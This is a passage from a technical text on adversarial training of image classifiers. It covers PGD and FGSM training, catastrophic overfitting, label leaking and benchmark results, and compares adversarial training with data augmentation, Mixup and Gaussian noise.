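The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the model classifies x correctly. The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of how well the model classifies, whereas the adversarial penalty shrinks once the margins are large. Deep networks have no such formula for the attack's effect, so the training program has to run an attack.

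### One training step

A single step with PGD goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, for example 128, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point.
3. Feed the attacked images through the network and compute the average loss against the original labels.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
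5. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

The program discards the attacked images after each update because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image, since each image gets a new one every time it is used in training. They also kept the random crops and flips, so adversarial training normally includes data augmentation.

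### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although an attacker would respond to the new weights with a different one. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains why this can still work. For a single image, let φ(θ) be the largest loss over the allowed set, and suppose that exactly one perturbation δ* reaches it. If the loss is smooth in the weights, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

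A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss φ directly, and also by slightly shifting the worst perturbation δ*. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, this shift makes almost no difference to the loss, and only the direct effect remains. The gradient of the loss on the attacked image is therefore the gradient of φ. Its negative is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ.

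Real networks break the theorem's assumptions in two ways. First, their loss is not smooth everywhere, because common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) create kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. Second, PGD finds a local peak of the loss, which need not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues respond that the theorem still applies to the smaller region in which that peak is the highest. The training step therefore makes progress against the example that PGD found, but a worse example may remain elsewhere in Δ.

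A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that any of the tied perturbations gives a descent direction, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* provides a counterexample. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the largest loss, with gradients with respect to the weights of (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size t against the first gradient changes the two losses by −5t and +3t, so the worst-case loss rises however small t is. A small step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

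Exact ties may be rare, but the restart study found many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so near-ties are probably common. The paper proposes a corrected direction, which improved robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs using batch statistics). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and according to the paper, current theory cannot explain why.

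Adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge either. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which attacker and classifier alternate best responses. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. Practical training takes small gradient steps instead of full best responses, so the proof does not carry over directly. The main reason to trust adversarial training is that it works in experiments. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training.

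### The 2014 objective

Szegedy's group had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but the L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM made the idea practical. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \tfrac12\, J(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12\, J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

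The equal weighting was a first guess and was not tuned. With adversarial training, a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence on the FGSM images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted adversarial training to improve accuracy on clean digits as well as robustness. It lowered the clean error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. In later experiments on photographs, clean accuracy usually fell instead.

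### The 2017 recipe for CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean half of the loss and replaced FGSM with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they trained with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, then tested the network on all 10,000 evaluation images with 20 steps of the same size. The next table compares two sizes of residual network, a standard convolutional design, under three kinds of training. The wide version has layers ten times as wide.

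| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same network trained ordinarily, with the same crops and flips, reached only 3.5% under PGD. They called the robustness significant but still far from satisfactory. Attacks made without access to the network's weights did less damage. The robust network's accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples computed on a separate adversarially trained copy, and 86.0% on examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy.

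Model size matters because robust classification is harder than ordinary classification. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each training image on the correct side of the decision boundary, not just the image itself. A boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these boxes, and one that avoids them all may need to be much more complicated.

The smallest network that Mądry and colleagues tried on MNIST had only 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers. It learned the digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training it predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy on unmodified images by 7.9 points and its accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had also found that larger networks benefited more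 from adversarial training on ImageNet, although they used one-step attacks instead of PGD.

### What the attack costs

Each PGD step needs one forward pass and one backward pass to get the input gradient. A seven-step attack therefore takes seven pairs of passes, and updating the weights takes one more. Each update thus takes eight pairs, compared with one in ordinary training.

Measured times match this closely. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same graphics card. An epoch (one pass through the training images) took 104.94 seconds with seven-step PGD and 13.08 seconds, almost exactly an eighth as long, with a method that uses only one pair of passes per update.

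"Free" adversarial training, by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, reduces computation by using one backward pass to get both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels. The program updates the weights and the perturbation together, and repeats this several times on the same batch. But free training needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD needed 10, and both took about 17.5 minutes. One-step FGSM training, at 25.36 seconds per epoch, reached the same accuracy in 6.3 minutes.

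A faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic sped up all three. Mądry and colleagues' original code, run on the same hardware, needed 205 epochs and about 83 hours. It used a different network, so the times are not directly comparable, but much of the difference clearly did not come from the attack. Even so, for a given network and number of epochs, multi-step training takes several times as long as ordinary training, which is why researchers kept returning to one-step attacks.

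### Label leaking

Testing the FGSM-trained networks in the table only with FGSM would overstate their robustness. The wide network correctly classifies 95.1% of FGSM images, more than the 90.3% of clean images it gets right, but its accuracy on PGD images is zero.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet in 2016. Their Inception v3 network, trained on FGSM images, scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with ε = 8/255. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, which follows a simple pattern, moving pixel values up or down by equal steps. A network that learns to recognise this pattern can infer the label from it without using the object itself.

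They suggested an attack that does not use the true label, such as one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When they trained and tested with this attack, the anomaly disappeared. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images at 8/255. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of adversarial training. The attack's use of the true label may therefore not fully explain label leaking.

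Removing the leak did not make the networks robust to stronger attacks. Against an iterative version of the least-likely-class attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 3.0% and an ordinarily trained one scored 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this did not help, and they suspected they needed much larger networks. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded by training on PGD attacks, using the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

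### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can work if it starts from a random point in the allowed set and uses a step of 10/255, slightly larger than the budget of 8/255. After about 12 minutes of training, the network's accuracy was 83.81% on clean images and 46.06% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% when training started from the original image with the other settings the same, and also when it used a random start with a step of 16/255.

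They described the method as equally effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates its effectiveness. In their own comparison, PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, more than four points higher.

The failed runs became fairly robust at first, but then their accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects PGD training. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

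*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) measured the collapse more finely by saving the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during that time, so someone who watched only clean accuracy and performance against the training attack would have thought the run was going well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse through the linear approximation behind FGSM. One step finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed set, which is roughly true early in training. At the collapse, gradients at nearby points start to differ sharply and the loss becomes strongly curved, so a single large step no longer finds the perturbations that cause errors. This is a form of gradient masking produced by the training itself. From then on, the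 FGSM images are barely harder to classify than clean ones, and the procedure is in effect ordinary training.

Researchers also disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that plain FGSM fails because it changes every pixel value by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making PGD also change every pixel value by exactly ε. The resulting network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so the smaller changes do not seem to matter.

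Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With a step of 10/255, the average length is about the same as if every pixel value had moved by 7/255. So they trained using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. When training was stopped before any collapse, this reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-start method. This is convincing evidence for their explanation. It also means that the random start only postpones the problem. In their experiments, it extended the workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found a similar delay in longer training, where a random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

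### Remedies and newer explanations

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single training batch to detect the collapse, and kept the network from just before it. With plain FGSM training, that network had 38.86% robust accuracy. Another remedy is to switch to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) did this, and robustness came back each time, even without a random start.

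Other methods try to prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes differences in direction between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. N-FGSM uses larger random noise. *SORA* (2026) also describes methods that adapt the size of the attack step, one of them separately for each image.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 offer further explanations of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that shortly before the collapse, a few attacked images have a lower loss than the originals, although the attack is meant to raise it. Its method, AAER, penalises the network for these abnormal examples. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsing network almost completely loses the features it had used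 for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to give a set response to a hidden trigger pattern. Here the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, which is close to Kurakin and colleagues' idea of label leaking.

These accounts mostly describe symptoms, and several could be true at once. Pan investigated why training does not undo the damage. Pan kept a running average of the weights from recent updates, and this averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the training loss is nearly the same for the robust and fragile weights, training does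 not push the network back toward the robust ones.

Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and, if accuracy has dropped, reset the weights to their average. This prevented the collapse in all the reported runs, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it failed. The remedy requires the averaged weights to stay robust for long enough, and it did not work for plain FGSM training. Pan also found that three-step PGD is too weak for the check, because accuracy under three small steps rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

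These methods used to be difficult to compare because each paper had its own network and schedule. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty of them under the same training setup, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and no extra data. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
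| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| AAER | 77.67% | 47.38% | 31 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| LIET (keeps label information out of the attack) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
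| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. They do beat plain PGD, but PGD with averaged weights is the fairer comparison, because the one-step methods used averaging too. The best one-step method scores 0.4 points lower than that version but takes about 40% of the time, which is still a worthwhile trade-off. The table also leaves out some failures. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the results don't reflect any later collapse. This is probably why plain FGSM scores 37.28% here rather than zero.

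### The limits of the protection

Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. The training program never finds the true inner maximum, so the training loss covers only the examples it did find. For very small networks, researchers can calculate the exact worst-case accuracy after training. Wong and colleagues did this for an MNIST network trained with PGD. At ε = 0.1, the network's accuracy was 97.66% under a PGD attack, but its exact worst-case accuracy was 96.7%, so the attack had overestimated robustness by about one point. The calculation would have taken too long at ε = 0.3 or for networks trained on larger datasets.

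The choice of loss further weakens the case for a guarantee. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that training uses a stand-in loss such as cross-entropy, when the real aim is to avoid errors. Suppose one allowed change to an image gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, where the first class is correct, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. The first change has the higher cross-entropy loss (0.92 compared with 0.80), so a perfect loss maximiser would choose it, but only the second causes an error. The network would then train on an image it already classifies correctly, and the adversarial example would remain.

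Protection is also weaker at larger budgets, even when the training budget rises to match. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, PGD-trained networks had a robust accuracy of 50.48% at 8/255 and 30.65% at 16/255. An attacker who exceeds the training budget can make changes that the network was never trained to resist. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, resisted attacks at all smaller budgets, but its accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3.

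That network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to see how it worked. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each set every pixel value below some threshold to zero. A dark pixel therefore has no effect unless the attacker can raise it above the threshold. This works well for digits, where pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, but photographs have no such gap between light and dark. The thresholding may also explain why the protection ends so abruptly. The researchers also tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image.

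Adversarial training in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another, since an ℓ2 budget allows some changes that an ℓ∞ budget forbids. The same MNIST network seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks, and kept fairly good accuracy at a perturbation size of 4.5, where the changes could also confuse people. But the attack was PGD, which relies on gradients, and the first layer's gradient is zero for pixels below the threshold, so some of that apparent robustness may be due to gradient masking.

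Spatial changes are outside the allowed set. Shifting a photograph by one pixel, or rotating it slightly, can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a light one, which is a far larger change than 8/255. The min-max objective does not limit the loss on such images. Mądry and colleagues' recipe handles shifts through random cropping, which is ordinary data augmentation.

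## Random transformations compared with worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training, which researchers sometimes describe as a kind of data augmentation, also trains a network on altered images, but it chooses them very differently from ordinary augmentation. This difference has a large effect on robustness when images have thousands of pixel values.

### The three objectives

With N training images, ordinary training, training with augmentation alone and adversarial training look for weights θ that minimise these three quantities:

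$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

$$\text{augmented:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{A}}\; J(\theta, T(x_i), y_i)$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; J(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

In the augmented objective, T is a random transformation such as a crop or a flip, 𝒜 is the distribution it is drawn from, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible draws. In practice, the training program draws one transformation each time it uses an image, and the averaging happens over many epochs.

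An image can have a low average loss over its allowed versions even if one version has a high loss. Suppose an image has 1,000 allowed versions, of which 999 have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 10. The image's loss is about 0.02 under the augmented objective, which uses the average, and 10 under the adversarial objective, which uses the maximum. Because a maximum is never lower than an average over the same set, a low adversarial loss guarantees a low average loss on random noise within the same budget, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out.

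Augmentation can increase the number of adversarial errors. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) describes a classifier that is too simple to classify every image correctly. If the augmentation adds many copies of the images it misclassifies, fitting those copies can move the decision boundary to a worse position for the other images.

The distribution 𝒜 stays the same throughout training, whereas the worst perturbation δ depends on the network's weights θ and can change whenever they do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that augmentation methods use no information about the model.

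Data augmentation and adversarial training cover different sets of images. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, most values in an 8-bit image can take 17 levels, so a CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Nearly all of them look like the original with faint noise. Flips and shifts usually fall outside this set, so the network learns almost nothing from them about the small changes an attacker would use.

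Random noise within the perturbation budget removes this last difference, because the attacker could have chosen any of the same noisy images. It is still a poor substitute for an attack because of the other two differences.

### A score with 3,072 weights

A classifier could multiply each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and add up the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "ship". In this example, every weight is m or −m, and a photograph of a cat scores 10m.

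An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes push the score the same way. If each value instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The average shift is zero, and because the variances of independent changes add up, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of values:

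$$\text{worst shift} = \tfrac{8}{255}\, m \times 3072 \approx 96m, \qquad \text{random shift (standard deviation)} = \tfrac{8}{255}\, m \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7m$$

To change the label from cat to ship, random noise would have to produce a shift of more than 5.7 standard deviations in the right direction, which happens about once in 200 million tries. An attacker needs to move each value by only about 0.8/255, roughly a tenth of the budget. In an 8-bit image, where values can only move in whole steps, changing 2,551 values by one step each would be enough.

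The ratio between the two shifts is √3072, or about 55, regardless of the budget or the size of the weights. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388.

The gap directly affects training. Suppose m is 0.5, so the cat's score is 5, and the classifier uses the logistic loss. The loss on the original image is about 0.007, the average loss over random changes of ±8/255 is about 0.010, and the worst-case loss is about 43. Training on the noisy images therefore barely changes the classifier's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called such noise "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples, and noted that it often makes an image easier to classify. Their control networks, trained on noisy digits, still misclassified more than 86% of FGSM images.

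### Why more random samples do not close the gap

Drawing more random perturbations and keeping the most damaging one helps surprisingly little. The largest shift among N draws averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which in the example is about 6m for a thousand draws, 9m for a million and 11m for a billion. A draw matches the worst perturbation only if all 3,072 random signs are right, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹²⁵. Reaching even half of the worst shift would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ draws.

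Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, proved a related limit for training. They added randomly perturbed copies of the training points, each at ℓ2 distance r from its original, and considered every linear classifier that gets all the originals and copies right. They then asked how far the decision boundary is guaranteed to be from the original points. With probability at least 1 − p, the guaranteed distance is no more than

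$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/p)}{d}}$$

where N is the total number of copies and d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072 and p = 1%, a million copies guarantee at most 11% of r, and a billion guarantee at most 13%. Getting close to r requires a number of copies that grows exponentially with d.

This limit applies to the least robust classifier that fits the data, and a real training run may find a more robust one. Rajput and colleagues also show that much larger noise avoids the problem. With 10,000 copies of each image, the noise could be up to about 18 times as long as the largest distance that any linear classifier can keep from the training images. The number of copies needed to guarantee a fixed fraction of that distance then grows only polynomially. If the noise is larger still, copies from different classes can overlap so much that no linear classifier separates them. Noise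 can therefore protect against small worst-case changes, but only if it is far larger than those changes, as in training with strong Gaussian noise.

### How typical the example is

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, up to constant factors, a linear classifier with d input values tolerates random noise √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation when both are measured in the ℓ2 norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended this to other norms. For ℓ∞ changes, the ratio is about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. With 3,072 input values, this is 55 for equal weights, which a real classifier is unlikely to have, and about 44 for weights that point in a random direction. The gap arises because the classifier adds up weak evidence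 from many pixels. If it uses only one pixel value, the ratio is 1, and random noise is about as dangerous as an attack.

Franceschi and colleagues proved a similar result for deep networks if the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. They tested the result on VGG-19, a convolutional network, with 200 ImageNet photographs. Their formula, using one constant estimated from a linear classifier of handwritten digits, accurately predicted how much random noise the network could tolerate.

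They also predicted how coarsely pixel values could be rounded before the network's answer changed. Rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, and most photographs kept their label with as few as 3 bits per value, which leaves only eight levels and visibly distorts the picture. Yet a much smaller perturbation, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer when the direction was chosen adversarially.

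### Is adversarial training just data augmentation?

Rajput and colleagues describe adversarial training as "adaptive data augmentation", and *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) calls it "worst-case augmentation". These descriptions are fair, since each step trains the network on altered images with their original labels. But calling it "just" augmentation would suggest that a fixed or random set of altered images would work equally well. Methods that fall between ordinary augmentation and adversarial training are a good test of this claim.

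### Stored adversarial images

Attacking a trained network once and adding the altered images to the training set would take much less computation than adversarial training. The attack would still use input gradients and stay within the perturbation budget, but the images would not depend on the network being trained.

In the 3,072-weight classifier, every stored cat image contains a perturbation that lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others. If retraining reverses the signs of half the weights, the stored perturbation raises the score through 1,536 values and lowers it by the same amount through the other 1,536, so the score does not change. A perturbation computed for the new weights still shifts the score by 96m. If the new weights also fit the original photographs, the loss on the whole training set is low and further training changes them little, although the classifier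 is as fragile as before.

In this example, all the stored cats contain one pattern and all the stored ships contain its reverse, so a classifier could also use the pattern as a shortcut to tell them apart. This would be a form of label leaking.

Measurements on MNIST support the idea that perturbations are partly specific to a network. Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images computed on it, but only 40.9% of those computed on their adversarially trained network. An attack can therefore be less than half as effective when it is computed on a different network from the one it targets, although this experiment did not directly test training on stored images. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, repeats the advice to generate new adversarial examples at every training step.

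A fixed set of extra images can help in principle. Rajput and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with d input values, adding d + 1 well-placed points is enough to produce the most robust boundary, while adding fewer cannot guarantee any distance between the boundary and the training data. For CIFAR-10 images, d + 1 is 3,073. But choosing these points requires already knowing the most robust boundary, which is what training is supposed to find.

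Training perturbations need to be close to the worst case as well as computed against the current model. FGSM training computes new perturbations at every step, but the resulting model can still fail completely against PGD.

### The worst of k rotations and shifts

Some attacks search a much smaller set than the pixel changes in an ℓ∞ budget. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. Each transformation has only three parameters (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so they could test a grid of 775 combinations, made from 31 angles and 25 shifts. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

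Testing all 775 transformations at every training step would take far too long. Instead, the researchers drew 10 random transformations of each training image, ran the network on all of them, and trained on the one with the highest loss. This is called worst-of-k training, here with k = 10. When k = 1, it is ordinary random augmentation, and as k grows, it approaches training on the transformation with the highest possible loss. Ten forward passes and one backward pass made training take about six times as long.

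| Dataset | Training | Unmodified images | One random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst of 10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
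| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of 10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation does much better here than the 3,072-weight example would suggest, raising worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.80% to 58.90%. The transformations vary in only three numbers, so random draws during training come close to most of those an attacker could choose.

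Even when the set of transformations is small, training on random ones is less effective than training on the worst ones. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by ten points, while worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unmodified images. Both methods drew from the same range of transformations, so the difference came from selecting the transformation with the highest loss.

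The augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 90.92% on random transformations, 32 points more than on the worst ones, so a test using only random transformations would have missed much of its remaining weakness. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) points out that networks with rotation invariance built into their design had also been tested mostly on random transformations.

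Worst-of-k training uses no input gradients, which is an advantage for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues also tried 200 steps of gradient ascent on the angle and two shifts, which left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy. The worst of 10 random tries left it with 20.13%. The loss has many low peaks and flat regions as the angle and shifts vary, so gradient ascent often stops far from the worst transformation. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite for pixel changes, where nearly all the peaks had similar heights. Adversarial training therefore does not require input gradients, which are one way to search for the maximum loss.

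Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst perturbation when an image has thousands of pixel values. In the 3,072-weight example, the best of 10 random perturbations shifts the score by about 2.7m on average, less than 3% of the worst shift. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* notes that its version of worst-case augmentation assumes all the transformations can be listed, which is easy for 775 rotations and shifts but impossible for 10³⁷⁸⁰ pixel changes.

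Training on the worst-case perturbations from one set also gives little protection against those from another. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations had a worst-case accuracy on rotations and shifts of 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and 1.20% on MNIST, compared with 26.02% for the standard MNIST network. Combining a pixel attack with a rotation and shift lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

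### Mixup

Mixup, which randomly blends images and their labels, is a form of data augmentation, but *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a mathematical link between it and the adversarial objective.

The Mixup loss can be rewritten so that each image keeps its own label and moves part of the way towards another random training image. If the mixing proportion is uniform between 0 and 1, the average move is a third of the way. A second-order expansion of this loss, which keeps its slope and curvature but drops higher-order terms, gives approximately the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on how quickly the network's output changes with the pixels. A similar expansion of the adversarial loss also contains the length of the output's gradient, so both losses can penalise a network whose output changes steeply near a training image.

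Zhang and colleagues proved that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximate adversarial loss, in which each image has its own ℓ2 budget:

$$\eta_i = \bar{\mu}\; c\; \left|\cos\big(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i\big)\right|$$

μ̄ is the average fraction of the way that an image moves (a third in the uniform case), c is the length of the shortest training image, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient of the network's output lines up with the image. Minimising the Mixup loss therefore keeps this adversarial loss low.

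The proof depends on several conditions:

- There are two classes, and training uses the logistic loss.
- The network already classifies every training image correctly.
- The model is a linear classifier or a fully connected network with ReLU or max-pooling, in both cases without added constants.
- Second-order expansions replace both the Mixup loss and the adversarial loss.

The last condition is hard to justify for photographs, because an expansion is most reliable for small changes, and moving a third of the way from a photograph of a cat to one of a ship is a very large change. Zhang and colleagues found that their approximation followed the true Mixup loss closely, but they tested it on a toy dataset of points in a plane.

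The budget is a bigger problem, because it depends on how robust the classifier already is. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the length of an image times the cosine is the image's distance from the decision boundary. With uniform mixing, η is therefore at most a third of that distance. In the 3,072-weight example, the cat is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from the boundary, so the bound covers a budget of at most 0.06, compared with the standard 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than 0.3/255 per value. No perturbation that small could change the prediction anyway. If the classifier became more fragile, the budget would also shrink.

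Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the budget depends on the weights, and they give further conditions under which it stays above a fixed level. They also report that the smallest cosine in one small network rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. That experiment is weak evidence about images because it used 100 random points with only ten values each. Two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/3 in ten dimensions, but only about 1/55 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 color image.

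*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* claims only that Mixup can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leaves its use with adversarial training against PGD to future work. In its attack experiment, which used FGSM on photographs of house numbers, the Mixup network did much better than an ordinary one. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* tested CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Mixup lowered the error rate on clean images but had the highest error rate under attack of the augmentation methods compared.

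## Training with Gaussian noise

Of the common forms of data augmentation, Gaussian noise comes closest to making a network robust. The training program draws a separate random number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, adds it to that value, and keeps the image's label. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is equivalent to about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale.

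Training with Gaussian noise gives a classifier little protection against an attacker when the noise is weak, and more when it is strong. If a classifier trained with strong noise also takes a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of each image, it can come with a proof that no small perturbation changes its answer.

### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small noise does to training. Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². A little noise raises the output about as often as it lowers it, so the first-order effect on the error averages to zero. The square of the change does not average to zero, and the average error becomes approximately

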